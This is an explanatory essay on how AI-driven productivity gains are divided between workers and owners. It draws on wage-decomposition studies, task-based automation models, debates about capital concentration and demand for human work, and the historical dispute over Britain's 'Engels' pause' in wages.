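# Who gets the gains from AI: why higher productivity does not automatically reach the median worker

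## What it takes for productivity to reach the median worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) can raise labour productivity, the amount an economy produces per hour of work. Two centuries of growth in labour productivity have made the industrial countries many times richer. A worker's pay depends on productivity and on how the economy divides its output, first between workers and the owners of firms, machines and land, and then between high earners and everyone else. If the division shifts against the worker in the middle of the pay scale, output can rise for years while that worker's pay hardly moves.

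US officials disagree about how AI will affect living standards. Fortune (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Kevin Warsh expect it to make the country richer and lower prices. It also reported that workers' share of US income is at its lowest on record. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) described one future in which AI helps the least experienced workers most and another in which a few firms and their shareholders collect the returns. He declined to predict which would happen.

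### The argument and where it comes from

Some economists and philosophers hold that in a rich country the division of output now matters more to the median worker than its amount. In its strongest form, the argument is that a rich economy already produces enough for everyone to live well, and that growth of 1% or 2% a year adds to this slowly. When most of the addition goes to owners and high earners, the median worker gains little, so shifting the division back towards the middle would be worth many years of such growth. AI strengthens the argument because machines that take over people's tasks can raise output while shrinking labour's share of it. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) places the choice inside the firm, which can use the gain to raise wages or shorten hours, to expand, or to cut staff and keep the surplus.

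The idea goes back at least to the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848. Book IV, chapter VI considers an economy whose capital and population have stopped growing, a prospect that earlier economists dreaded but Mill rather liked. He wrote that only poorer countries still needed more production, and that in the most advanced, "what is economically needed is a better distribution". He doubted that all the mechanical inventions yet made had lightened anyone's daily work. In his view, they had allowed a larger population to live the same life of drudgery and manufacturers to make fortunes.

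Mill wanted laws favouring equality of fortunes, including a cap on what one person could inherit, but he thought such laws could not permanently raise the poorest by themselves. Population growth also had to slow, he believed, because a larger population would absorb the gains. This part of his argument has dated, because birth rates fell as the industrial countries grew richer, and wages there rose far above their 1848 level. If those countries had taken Mill's advice and stopped caring about production, they would have given up most of that rise.

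In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that growth would make living standards in progressive countries four to eight times higher within a century. He based this on compound interest, since capital that grows by 2% a year multiplies seven and a half times in a hundred years. He expected "technological unemployment" on the way, because people would find ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it, but he called this a temporary maladjustment. In the long run he proposed sharing the remaining work widely, perhaps through a fifteen-hour week.

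Keynes reasoned about the average person and assumed that productivity gains would be widely shared. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points out that the well-off have instead taken most of the gains since the 1980s, when working hours stopped falling. Reductions in working hours can be shared unequally too. The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Fortune (2026) interviewed in April, equates 40% unemployment with a three-day working week. Both cut total hours by two fifths, but unemployment concentrates the cut on those who lose their jobs, while a shorter week spreads it across all workers.

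### Terms, and three routes to a household

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for price changes. The labour share is the share of income that workers receive as wages and benefits. Statisticians calculate it for the whole economy or for businesses alone, and the two series can differ, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which series it comes from.

The median worker earns more than half of all workers and less than the other half. Mean pay is total pay divided by the number of workers, or by total hours worked for hourly pay. Suppose five people work the same hours and earn $10, $15, $20, $25 and $80 an hour. The median is $20 and the mean is $30. If the top earner's pay rises to $130, the mean rises to $40 and the median stays at $20.

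A real wage is pay adjusted for prices. The consumption wage adjusts for the prices of what workers buy, and the product wage for the prices of what they make. If AI makes business software cheaper while rent and food cost the same, a programmer whose pay doesn't change has a higher product wage but the same consumption wage.

Higher output can reach a household through pay, prices, ownership or transfers. Employers may pay more for each hour. Competition may force firms to pass on lower costs, so that the same wage buys more, though Barr warns that this happens less if a few AI firms dominate their market. A household may also own part of the firms that gain, or the government may tax the gains and distribute them as cash or services. Few households own much. Barr reports that the bottom half of US households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the top tenth hold 59%. That is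 why Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, include the taxation and ownership of capital among the possible responses to scenarios in which productivity, inequality and capital's share of income all rise.

### Splitting median pay into its parts

Pay and prices fit into one accounting identity, an equation that is true by definition. Uguccioni and Sharpe (2016), in *Decomposing the Productivity-Wage Nexus in Selected OECD Countries, 1986-2013*, derive it in three steps. Mean pay per hour equals the labour share times income per hour. Income per hour equals labour productivity times the price of output. Dividing by consumer prices turns money pay into real pay, and multiplying by the ratio of median to mean pay moves from the average worker to the middle one:

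**median real pay = labour productivity × labour share × (median pay ÷ mean pay) × (output prices ÷ consumer prices)**

For small changes, growth in median real pay is the sum of the growth rates of the four factors: productivity, the labour share, the ratio of median to mean pay, and the ratio of output prices to consumer prices. "Pay" here includes benefits. Household surveys often leave benefits out, so researchers who take the median from them need a fifth term for employers' contributions to pensions and insurance.

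The table gives Uguccioni and Sharpe's results for five of their eleven countries, in percent or percentage points a year. In the last four columns, a positive number means the factor held median earnings back relative to productivity.

| Country | Productivity growth | Median real hourly earnings growth | Median lagging mean | Employer contributions and survey differences | Consumer prices outpacing output prices | Falling labour share |
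|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1986–2013 | 1.63 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Germany, 1994–2010 | 1.39 | 0.05 | 0.38 | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Denmark, 1987–2010 | 1.61 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.02 | −0.06 |
| United Kingdom, 1986–2013 | 1.65 | 1.26 | 0.49 | 0.10 | −0.32 | 0.11 |
| Norway, 1986–2010 | 1.80 | 2.09 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −1.16 | 0.38 |

Productivity grew at almost the same rate in Denmark, the United Kingdom and the United States, but median earnings grew at very different rates. Economists dispute how much of the American gap between productivity and median earnings comes from the choice of price index and pay series. The Danish gap comes almost entirely from employer contributions and mismatches between data sources, and workers who value their pensions may not count it as a loss. In Norway, an oil exporter, output prices rose so much faster than consumer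 prices that median earnings grew faster than productivity. Uguccioni and Sharpe stress that this is an accounting exercise that shows which factor moved but not why.

In one study of eleven countries, productivity grew faster than median earnings in eight. Schwellnus, Kappeler and Pionnier (2017), in *The Decoupling of Median Wages from Productivity in OECD Countries*, found the same tendency across 24 countries between 1995 and 2014 and concluded that rising productivity was "no longer sufficient" to raise the typical worker's real wage. The ratio of median to average wages fell in all but two countries, and labour shares fell in about two thirds. The labour share matters less in their results when they exclude housing, raw materials and the non-market sector, where asset prices, commodity prices or statistical conventions drive that share.

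### A worked example

In a hypothetical economy, an hour of work produces $100 of output. The labour share is 60%, so mean pay is $60 an hour, and the median worker earns 80% of the mean, or $48. Over ten years, productivity grows by 2% a year, or 22% in total. The labour share falls from 60% to 54%, and median pay falls 5% relative to the mean. Output prices and consumer prices move together.

Output per hour is now $121.90. Labour gets 54% of it, so mean pay is $65.83 an hour. The median worker earns 76% of the mean, about $50.03, a rise of 4%. If output were still divided as before, the same worker would earn $58.51. Owners' income per hour of work has risen from $40 to $56.07.

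A fall in the share from 60% to 54% is six percentage points, but the calculation uses the proportional fall, which is 10%: 1.22 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 1.04, a gain of about 4%. Adding the percentage changes (22 − 10 − 5) gives 7%, which is too high because adding is accurate only when the changes are small.

The example describes a harsh decade by recent standards. The median falls 5% relative to the mean over ten years, or about 0.5% a year, which is close to the American figure in the table. But the labour share falls about 1% a year, nearly twice as fast as in Ireland, which had the fastest fall in Uguccioni and Sharpe's study.

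### Which limit binds

The claim that the division of output now holds the median worker back more than production does is a claim about which constraint is most binding. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) developed this idea for governments of developing countries that lack the political capital to fix everything at once. The most binding constraint is the one where a slight loosening would raise welfare the most. It need not be the most conspicuous obstacle. A country that taxes foreign borrowing heavily may gain almost nothing from lifting the tax if it lacks projects worth investing in.

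Which constraint binds therefore depends on the outcome. Hausmann and colleagues wanted faster growth, because they thought it the most direct way to raise living standards in poor countries. Here the outcome is the median worker's real pay, and the example gives these results after ten years:

| Productivity growth a year | Division of output | Change in median real pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unchanged | 0% |
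| 2% | unchanged | +22% |
| 2% | shifts as in the example | +4% |
| 0% | shifts as in the example | −14.5% |
| 3.6% | shifts as in the example | +22% |

Productivity growth still matters, because without it the median worker gains nothing unless the division of income changes. Growth also softened the effect of the shift in that division, which would otherwise have cut median pay by about a seventh.

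We can't settle the dispute with the identity alone, because its factors multiply, so a 1% rise in productivity raises median pay by exactly as much as a 1% rise in the labour share (from 54% to 54.54%, say). The answer depends on how far and how fast each factor can move, and with what drawbacks. Undoing the whole shift in the example would raise median pay by 17%, as much as eight years of 2% growth. If unions and legislators could do that in five years, division would be the better target, since growth would raise median pay by only 10% in that time. If it took them thirty years, growth alone would have raised it by 81%.

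### The case for growth

The economist Robert Lucas put the opposing view bluntly in *The Industrial Revolution* (2004), calling the focus on distribution "the most seductive, and in my opinion the most poisonous" of the tendencies that harm sound economics. World production per person grew by 2.3% a year from 1960 to 2000, enough to more than double the average living standard. Lucas wrote that virtually none of the gain in well-being since the Industrial Revolution came from direct redistribution from rich to poor.

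The arithmetic supports him over long periods. Productivity that grows by 2% a year multiplies 7.2 times in a century. If the division of income worsens once, as in the example, and then stays the same, median pay still multiplies 6.2 times. Redistribution can raise median pay only so far without growth. If the owners in the example received nothing and every worker earned the same, median pay would rise from $48 to $100, an increase that 2% annual growth would produce in 37 years. The real limit is lower because some income has to pay for new machines.

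This argument's weak point is its assumption that the division of income worsens only once. If it worsened every decade as it does in the example, a century of growth would multiply productivity by 7.2 and median pay by 1.5. The labour share would fall to 21%, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that compounding helps the median worker only if the other factors stay roughly constant. Lucas's figures cannot be used to test that condition because they compare countries by average income, and his chart of the world distribution assumes that everyone in a country receives the average, which he acknowledges is false.

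Uguccioni and Sharpe's own data offer better evidence for his side. Median earnings grew by more than 2% a year in Ireland, Finland and Norway, the three countries with the fastest productivity growth, and by no more than 1.3% in any of the other eight. Eleven countries make a small sample, and Norway's result owes much to its export prices, but no country in the sample had rapid median earnings growth without rapid productivity growth.

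Two American studies compare the effects of growth and distribution directly, and they seem to disagree. *The fading American dream* (Chetty, Grusky and colleagues, 2017) estimates the share of children who earn more than their parents did, comparing family incomes at about age 30. That share fell from 92% for those born in 1940 to 50% for those born in 1984. For the 1980 cohort, it would have been 62% instead of 50% if GDP per working-age family had grown by 2.5% a year, as in the mid-twentieth century, instead of the actual 1.5%, with each income group keeping its present share of GDP. It would have been 80% if GDP had stayed as it was but families had divided it as they did when the 1940 cohort was 30. Passing 80% through growth alone would have required growth of more than 6% a year. The paper adds that the two changes reinforce each other.

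The US president's Council of Economic Advisers ranked the causes of the slowdown in middle incomes differently in 2015. According to Brookings, the Council found that the typical household would have had another $30,000 a year if productivity from 1973 to 2013 had kept growing at its 1948–1973 rate. Brookings concluded that slow productivity growth was the biggest source of the slowdown, ahead of inequality. The White House (2015) reported that median household income would have been about twice as high if productivity had kept growing at the older rate, the bottom 90% had kept a stable share of income, and women's employment had continued to rise.

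Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. In the faster-growth scenario of Chetty and colleagues, every income group keeps its share of a GDP that is about a third larger, so the median child's income is also about a third larger. Yet 38% of children still earn less than their parents did. Growth therefore deserves more weight when the goal is to raise the median worker's purchasing power than when it is to help more people out-earn their parents.

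Both exercises also change one thing while holding the other fixed, which assumes that dividing GDP differently would not change its size. Hausmann and colleagues warn against this, since loosening one constraint can tighten another. Autor and Kausik (2026) pose the sharpest challenge to the assumption in *Resolving the automation paradox*. In their model of a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labour share, and above it further automation raises wages even as labour's share of output shrinks. They estimate that the United States and eleven other industrialised countries are above that point, and they credit the falling labour share with 16% of US real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. If they are right, protecting the labour share could hold down wages. Their result doesn't settle the ratio of median to mean pay, and it depends on how machines affect the demand for labour.

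## How machines can raise output and lower wages: the economic models

The effect of a machine on wages depends on which work it takes over and how much more cheaply it does that work. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo study this by dividing production into tasks. A clothing firm, for instance, has to design, cut, sew, pack and keep accounts. For each task, the firm uses people or machines, whichever costs less. Automation happens when machines become able to do a task that only people could do before.

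*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) summarises two effects of automation on labour. The displacement effect lowers the demand for labour because machines now do part of the work. The productivity effect raises it because cheaper production expands output, and firms need people for the remaining tasks. Wages rise if the productivity effect is larger and fall if the displacement effect is larger. New tasks, such as repairing the machines or selling products they make possible, also raise the demand for labour.

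### A ten-task economy

Suppose production takes ten tasks and buyers always spend a tenth of their money on each. People do six of the tasks and machines do four. Workers then receive 60% of income, because in this simple case the labour share equals the share of tasks that people do. If an hour of work produces $100, mean pay is $60 an hour.

Machines then take over one of the six tasks, and the labour share falls from 60% to 50%. Mean pay was $60 an hour, so it now rises only if output per hour grows by more than 20%, from $100 to over $120. If output per hour grows by 5%, to $105, mean pay falls by 12.5%, to $52.50.

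| Growth in output per hour | Labour share afterwards | Mean pay per hour | Change in mean pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | $50.00 | −16.7% |
| 5% | 50% | $52.50 | −12.5% |
| 20% | 50% | $60.00 | 0% |
| 30% | 50% | $65.00 | +8.3% |
| 5% | 60%, after a new task for people | $63.00 | +5.0% |

In the last row, a new task for people replaces one that machines used to do. People again do six tasks out of ten, and their pay grows as fast as output.

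Automation raises output more when machines are much cheaper than workers. Suppose the economy has as many machines as workers, and a machine does a task as fast as a person. Machines cover four tasks and workers cover six, so more machine time is available for each task, and it costs a third less than a worker's time. Firms therefore automate a fifth task, which raises output by 2% and cuts mean pay by 15%. With five times as many machines as workers, machine time would cost about an eighth as much as a worker's, and automating the fifth task would raise output by 20%. Firms automate in both cases because even a small saving makes it worthwhile. Autor and Kausik use Acemoglu and Restrepo's term "so-so" for automation that displaces many workers and adds little to productivity.

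The loss in pay may be temporary. Automation raises the return on machines, which encourages owners to build more, and the extra machines make each worker more productive. In the economy that began with equal numbers, 38% more machines would bring mean pay back to its starting level.

The labour share matches the share of tasks done by people only while spending on each task stays constant. If automated products become so cheap that people spend less on them in total, spending shifts to work that people still do, and the labour share falls by less than the share of tasks they do.

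### A smaller share and a higher wage

In the first four rows of the table, the labour share falls by the same ten points, but pay ends up anywhere from 17% lower to 8% higher, so a falling labour share does not always mean a falling wage. Autor and Kausik believe that the United States had a falling labour share without a falling wage between 1954 and 2019. They estimate that when the US labour share falls by 1% (from 60% to 59.4%, say), output per hour rises by 3.4% and the mean wage by 2.4%. In the eleven other industrial countries they study, the labour share rose slightly on average between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this took away about 6% of those countries' recorded wage growth.

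The size of these estimates is less certain than the logic behind them, because it depends on the units used to measure capital. The formula uses the logarithm of capital per hour worked, so counting capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars would change the answer. The effect on wages also depends on why the labour share falls. If it falls because firms with market power raise their prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too.

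Yango reaches a similar conclusion about wages with a different model, in which firms invest in AI as well as ordinary equipment and households decide how much to save and how many children to have. Better AI raises wages unless it can replace labour much more easily than standard estimates suggest. But those estimates are based on past machinery, and AI that can do most of a person's job may be a much closer substitute for labour.

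### When AI replaces some workers and needs others

Mean pay can also rise while many workers lose. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) sort workers by their relation to AI rather than by skill level. Replaceable workers do tasks that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding and translation. Builders, such as machine-learning engineers, make the AI but could work elsewhere. A third group, which includes nurses, teachers and managers, neither builds AI nor competes with it.

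As AI spreads, firms use both AI and replaceable workers for the same tasks. They will pay no more for a worker than for AI that does the same job, so the wage of replaceable workers equals the price of AI. When AI becomes more productive, its price falls and their wage falls with it. Displaced workers in the ten-task economy could move to tasks that machines couldn't do, but replaceable workers have no such tasks to move to, because AI can do all their work in the rest of the economy.

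The same link raises builders' wages. If one builder can produce enough AI to do the work of four replaceable workers, competition among AI firms drives the builder's wage up to four times theirs. Other industries have to match that wage to keep such people. The third group's wages grow at the same rate as total output.

The table applies Jackson and Kanik's formulas to a simple case with equal numbers of builders and replaceable workers, no third group, and AI that only builders can make. Output and wages start at 100.

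| Replaceable workers that one builder's AI can stand in for | Output | Replaceable wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders that keeps replaceable workers at 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 106 | 71 | 141 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | 167 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | 213 | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

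Replaceable workers' wages fall before most of the gains in output arrive. By the time one builder's AI can do the work of two workers, the wage of replaceable workers has fallen by 29%, while output has grown by only 6%. AI is still a small part of the economy at that stage, so improving it adds little to total output, but its price already sets the wage of everyone who competes with it.

All the income in this version goes to workers, so the labour share stays at 100% even though half the workforce loses most of its pay. A stable labour share can therefore coincide with a fall in the median worker's pay.

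How long replaceable workers' wages keep falling depends on who builds AI. If these workers can help build it, for example by testing it, they gradually move into the AI industry. Once they have all moved, their wages start rising again with output. If AI takes over that work too, the gap between the two groups widens without limit.

Retraining replaceable workers as builders doesn't close the wage gap between the two groups either. Having more builders lowers their wages, but it also makes AI cheaper, which lowers replaceable workers' wages in the same proportion. Workers who retrain still gain, because they move to the higher wage.

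#### Taxes that leave everyone better off

Output grows, so the builders could make up the replaceable workers' losses and still gain. When the winners from a change could do this for the losers, the change meets what economists call the compensation principle. The AI economy in the table meets it at every stage, but a worker whose wage has halved benefits only if the government collects the tax and pays out the money.

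The tax rate depends on the goal. To keep replaceable workers at their old living standard, the government must tax builders at a rate that rises to 25% and then falls, because builders' wages eventually grow much faster than the amount replaceable workers need. To give both groups the same pay, the government must keep raising the rate, because the gap between their market wages keeps widening.

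Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same hours whatever the tax, so in their model taxing builders does not reduce output. In practice some engineers would work less or move abroad. But if AI also needs scarce chips, energy, land or data, the owners of those inputs gain in the same way as builders, and the government could tax them too.

#### What monopoly changes

A monopolist that controls AI charges more for it and sells less of it than competing firms would. Replaceable workers lose less, because the price of AI sets their wage, but builders gain less and total output is lower. The monopolist keeps part of the gain as profit.

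At first, taxing that profit raises too little to pay for transfers, because profits start near zero and grow slowly while replaceable workers lose pay from the beginning. In the economy shown in the table, profits cover the workers' losses only once one builder's AI can do the work of about six workers. Until then, the government must also tax builders to make up the difference.

A partial tax on profits doesn't change how much AI the monopolist chooses to sell, so the economy still loses output. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level would restore that output. Replaceable workers would then earn less before transfers, but the larger output could leave both groups better off after transfers.

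Jackson and Kanik leave out the cost of retraining and the time people spend looking for work, both of which would make the losses larger. They also leave out new kinds of work that AI might create, which could make the losses smaller.

### When machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI learns to do all economically valuable work, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without end. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Computers eventually take part in all bottleneck work, but people may still do some supplementary work without them.

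A worker's wage then settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an hour of someone's work would use computing power that could otherwise produce $30 of goods, that hour is worth $30. Supplementary work that firms leave to people pays less than the computing power needed to do it is worth, because firms would use computers if it paid more.

Wages stay above zero, but the labour share tends to zero. Suppose all human work together is worth 100 units of computing. If the economy also has 100 units of computers, labour receives half of all income. With 900 units of computers it receives 10%, and with 9,900 it receives 1%. The wage is the same in all three cases because only the income from computers has grown.

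This end point may be a long way off. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers together perform about 10²¹ operations per second and one human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸. On those figures, computing power would have to grow by a factor of about 80,000 to 8 million to match the brains of the world's 8 billion people, though AI may need much less than a brain's worth of computing for most jobs.

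#### Would wages be higher than today's?

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AI economy are at least as high as in an economy without AI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before it, they would earn the old wage. In a competitive economy such a move can't raise total output, so these workers must already be earning at least that much. The argument weakens if the zone needs land or energy, because AI firms may have driven up the price of both.

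The proof compares the AI economy with one that has no computers at all, so it doesn't show that wages would be higher than today's, as Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) point out in *Discussion*, their comment on Restrepo's chapter. People already work alongside a good deal of automation, and moving from there to full automation could make them worse off. Their comment cites research showing that wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job.

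Average wages could still rise well above today's. In an extension of the model, AI also does scientific research, which makes both people and computers more productive. Restrepo's formula for output then implies that wages grow indefinitely but more slowly than output, so the labour share still tends to zero. Wages also differ widely between people, because a person whose work takes little computing to copy earns little.

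How wages change along the way also depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, wages adjust gradually and total wages rise throughout. Wages move in jumps if the limit is AI's abilities. People whose tasks AI can't yet do earn a large premium, and they lose it suddenly when AI can do the last of those tasks.

### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to machines, a household's income depends on how many of them it owns. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument that wealth concentrates over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. When the rich bought more hammers, there were only so many hands to use them, so each hammer became less useful and the workers who used them became more valuable. As a result, returns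 fell and wages rose. If robots can use the hammers, this limit on the concentration of wealth disappears.

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt. If everyone owned the same mix of assets and all income came from capital, income would become as unequal as wealth is now.

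Trammell and Patel expect automation to increase inequality. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, which would gain little from automation. Company shares would gain much more, but 42% of Americans owned none in 2022, and the Gini coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest recorded in any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Because rich people save more and can invest in private companies closed to small savers, the gap would continue to grow. They conclude that little except a worldwide progressive tax on capital could stop it.

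In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) agrees that capital's share of income could rise a long way if robots replace workers easily. But he argues that it could reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if the stock of machines grew forever. The stock could grow forever only if each additional machine always earned enough to cover its loss of value and to persuade someone to save instead of spend.

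Fast progress makes it harder for capital's share of income to approach 100%, because it quickly makes equipment obsolete. Albrecht thinks advanced AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year. If savers also want a 3% return, new machines have to return 33% a year, however many already exist. Once the return drops below that, owners stop adding machines, and the capital share might settle at 60%, 70% or 80%.

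This is a strong objection to the claim that labour's share must vanish. It also applies to Restrepo, who assumes that computing power grows without limit and doesn't explain who would pay for it. But it is less reassuring for the median worker. If the capital share settled at 70%, the labour share would be 30%, half of what it was in the ten-task economy before automation, and output per hour would have to double to keep mean pay where it was.

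### Would people still pay for human work?

In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson replies differently to Trammell and Patel. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later 1% did. Machines replaced most farm workers, food became much cheaper, and people moved into better-paid jobs that nobody had imagined, such as podcasting. He expects this shift into new kinds of work to continue because people want to deal with other people. In his view, cheap AI art will make human art more valuable, and courtship and status will support an economy of their own.

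The history of farming only partly supports him. Farm workers could move to factories and offices because machines couldn't do the jobs there. Full automation would leave only work that people value because a person does it.

Thompson also asks whether robot ownership would matter if robots could meet every material need. That depends on how people with no wages and no shares would get the goods. Low prices help only people with an income, and the machines' owners would have no obligation to provide one.

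Trammell examined the demand for human work more formally in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He imagines a person whose satisfaction from machine-made goods K and human work L is:

**satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)**

Machine-made goods can give this person up to ten times as much satisfaction as human work can. But each extra unit adds less than the one before, and robots can keep making more while the amount of human work stays fixed. Suppose there is one unit of human work per person. People spend 9% of their money on human work when they each have one unit of machine-made goods, 52% when they have five, and 99% when they have ten. At ten units, machine-made goods are so cheap that almost all spending goes to concerts, sport and other things that need a person. Even a mild taste for human work could therefore keep the labour share high.

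Trammell then argues that this probably won't happen. Land and other natural resources are scarce too, and governments may spend without limit on weapons if their aim is to have more than their rivals. Human services also take up the customer's time. Someone who prefers a driverless taxi wouldn't take one with a driver even if the ride were free, and the more enjoyable machine-made entertainment becomes, the more a person gives up by going to a play.

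His strongest argument is that companies keep inventing new things to buy. Americans drink many times more soda than they did a century ago, and Coca-Cola can limit how much of its original drink it sells. If 7Up had been the only other soda, Coke's share of spending would have grown as 7Up became abundant. But companies invented many other drinks, and original Coke's share of soda sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20%. Human work would face the same competition from every new product that AI could design.

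Trammell also cites a 2023 study by the economist Joachim Hubmer, which found that richer Americans spend a larger part of their budget on goods that take a lot of labour to make. The US labour share fell anyway, because companies found new uses for machines faster than rising incomes increased the demand for labour. The market for live human performance is also small. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US output, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6% of output.

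Like Restrepo, Trammell distinguishes the labour share from the wage. He thinks wages would probably rise under full automation even as labour's share shrank, though he doesn't rule out wages falling to zero. He also warns that a few star entertainers could by themselves keep the labour share up while everyone else's wages became a tiny part of the economy.

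## Britain's Industrial Revolution: output, wages and profits, 1770–1870

In the economic models, automation can hold wages down until owners have built enough new machines for wages to rise again, but the models don't show how many years that takes. Britain was the first country to mechanise on a national scale. From about 1770, its textile, iron and engineering trades moved from hand tools to powered machinery. Economic historians still dispute how long workers waited for a share of the gains, and whether the gains went to owners in the meantime.

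There is no series for the median worker's pay in this period, so the closest substitute is the average earnings of manual workers. Working people made up about 61% of families in both 1798 and 1846, so the median worker was almost certainly one of them. The output figures are per worker because the records of hours worked are too sparse to calculate output per hour.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels published *The Condition of the Working Class in England*, which accused manufacturers of growing rich on their workers' misery. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period of lagging wages after him. Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while the average real wage rose by 12%. In the worst stretch, 1800 to 1830, output per worker grew by 0.63% a year and the real wage did not grow. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per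 worker, by 123% against 90%. The rate of profit on capital rose from about 10% in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, then levelled off.

Allen explains both phases with one model. Inventions made each worker more productive, which had the same effect as adding workers. In a country that was building towns quickly, every additional job needed housing, roads and a workplace, and employers could do little to replace these with labour. Allen estimates that if wages had risen by 10% relative to the cost of capital, firms would have used only about 2% more capital per worker. Capital therefore became scarce, its owners earned higher returns, and wages stagnated.

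The higher profits eventually ended the scarcity. Household budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so all the money for investment came from owners. Allen estimates that capitalists saved 19.6% of their profits and landlords 13.8% of their rents:

**investment as a share of income = 0.196 × profit share + 0.138 × rent share**

On Allen's figures, profits rose from about 26% of national income in 1800 to 38.5% in 1840, while rents fell from 18% to 12.5%. These shares imply that the investment rate rose from 7.6% to 9.3%, though the recorded rate rose further, to about 11%. By mid-century the capital stock had caught up with the new technology, and from then on real wages grew along with output per worker.

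Allen set the model's parameters from the division of income in 1770 and 1860, and it reproduced the timing of the turn in between. When he removed the faster technical progress, neither output per worker nor inequality rose in the model. Removing population growth instead kept wages close to output and eliminated the pause, because a smaller workforce needed less new capital.

If Allen is right, the growth that followed required the pause in wages. He writes that wages rising in line with productivity "was not a viable option", since owners had to receive more before they could invest more. That conclusion depends on treating owners' saving habits as fixed. By his figures, capitalists in 1840 saved about 7.5% of national income and spent 31%. Some of that spending supported small proprietors and their families. But if owners had saved a third of their profits instead of a fifth, they could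 have financed the same investment from a much smaller share of income.

### A dispute about prices

Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that labour's share of income fell at all. He first corrected the well-known comparison of output per worker with real wages. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 39% on the older growth estimates that Allen used, and the real wage rose by 18% on Allen's cost-of-living index. He then replaced the older estimates with annual national accounts that other historians published in 2015, which include a price index for everything the country produced.

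| Year | Output per worker (1770 = 100) | Consumption wage (1770 = 100) | Product wage (1770 = 100) | Labour share, Crafts | Labour share, Allen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.0% | 56.5% |
| 1800 | 113.8 | 109.3 | 104.2 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 1820 | 115.9 | 111.6 | 112.2 | 59.0% | 48.3% |
| 1830 | 124.7 | 114.3 | 124.3 | 60.7% | 49.9% |
| 1840 | 143.9 | 127.1 | 139.8 | 59.2% | 49.0% |
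| 1850 | 154.3 | 148.9 | 165.3 | 65.3% | 47.4% |
| 1860 | 164.1 | 154.7 | 167.1 | 60.2% | 44.4% |

Both wage columns start from the same money wages and differ only in the prices used to adjust them. Between 1800 and 1830 the consumption wage rose by 5% and the product wage by 19%. Workers spent most of their pay on food and housing, while Britain produced a great deal of cotton cloth and exported much of it. Machines made cloth much cheaper, which lowered the prices of British output by more than it lowered workers' cost of living.

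Foreign customers received part of the gain. Between 1801 and 1840, British export prices fell so far relative to import prices that a given quantity of exports bought 44% fewer imports.

The labour share is the product wage divided by output per worker, so using the consumption wage instead gives the wrong answer whenever consumer prices and output prices diverge. Crafts's figures for 1840 produce a labour share of 59%. Replacing the product wage with the consumption wage, and changing nothing else, lowers the share to 51%, close to Allen's 49%. Most of the disagreement about that year therefore comes from the choice of price index.

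Allen had anticipated part of this objection. He also calculated labour's share from money values, which needs no price index, and found that it fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But his national income figures came mainly from 1960s estimates, which the newer accounts have replaced. Other evidence also supports Crafts. An independent estimate puts the labour share at 57.8% in 1856, far above Allen's figures for 1850 and 1860. Allen's later work, which used contemporary tables of income by social class, puts it at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846.

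On Crafts's figures, the profit share still rose from 17% in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but this was mirrored by a fall in the landowners' share, from 22% to 8.5%. The consumption wage equals output per worker times the labour share times the ratio of output prices to consumer prices. Between 1770 and 1840 these three changed by factors of 1.44, 0.97 and 0.91, so the consumption wage rose by 27%. The change in relative prices reduced wage growth about three times as much as the fall in labour's share did.

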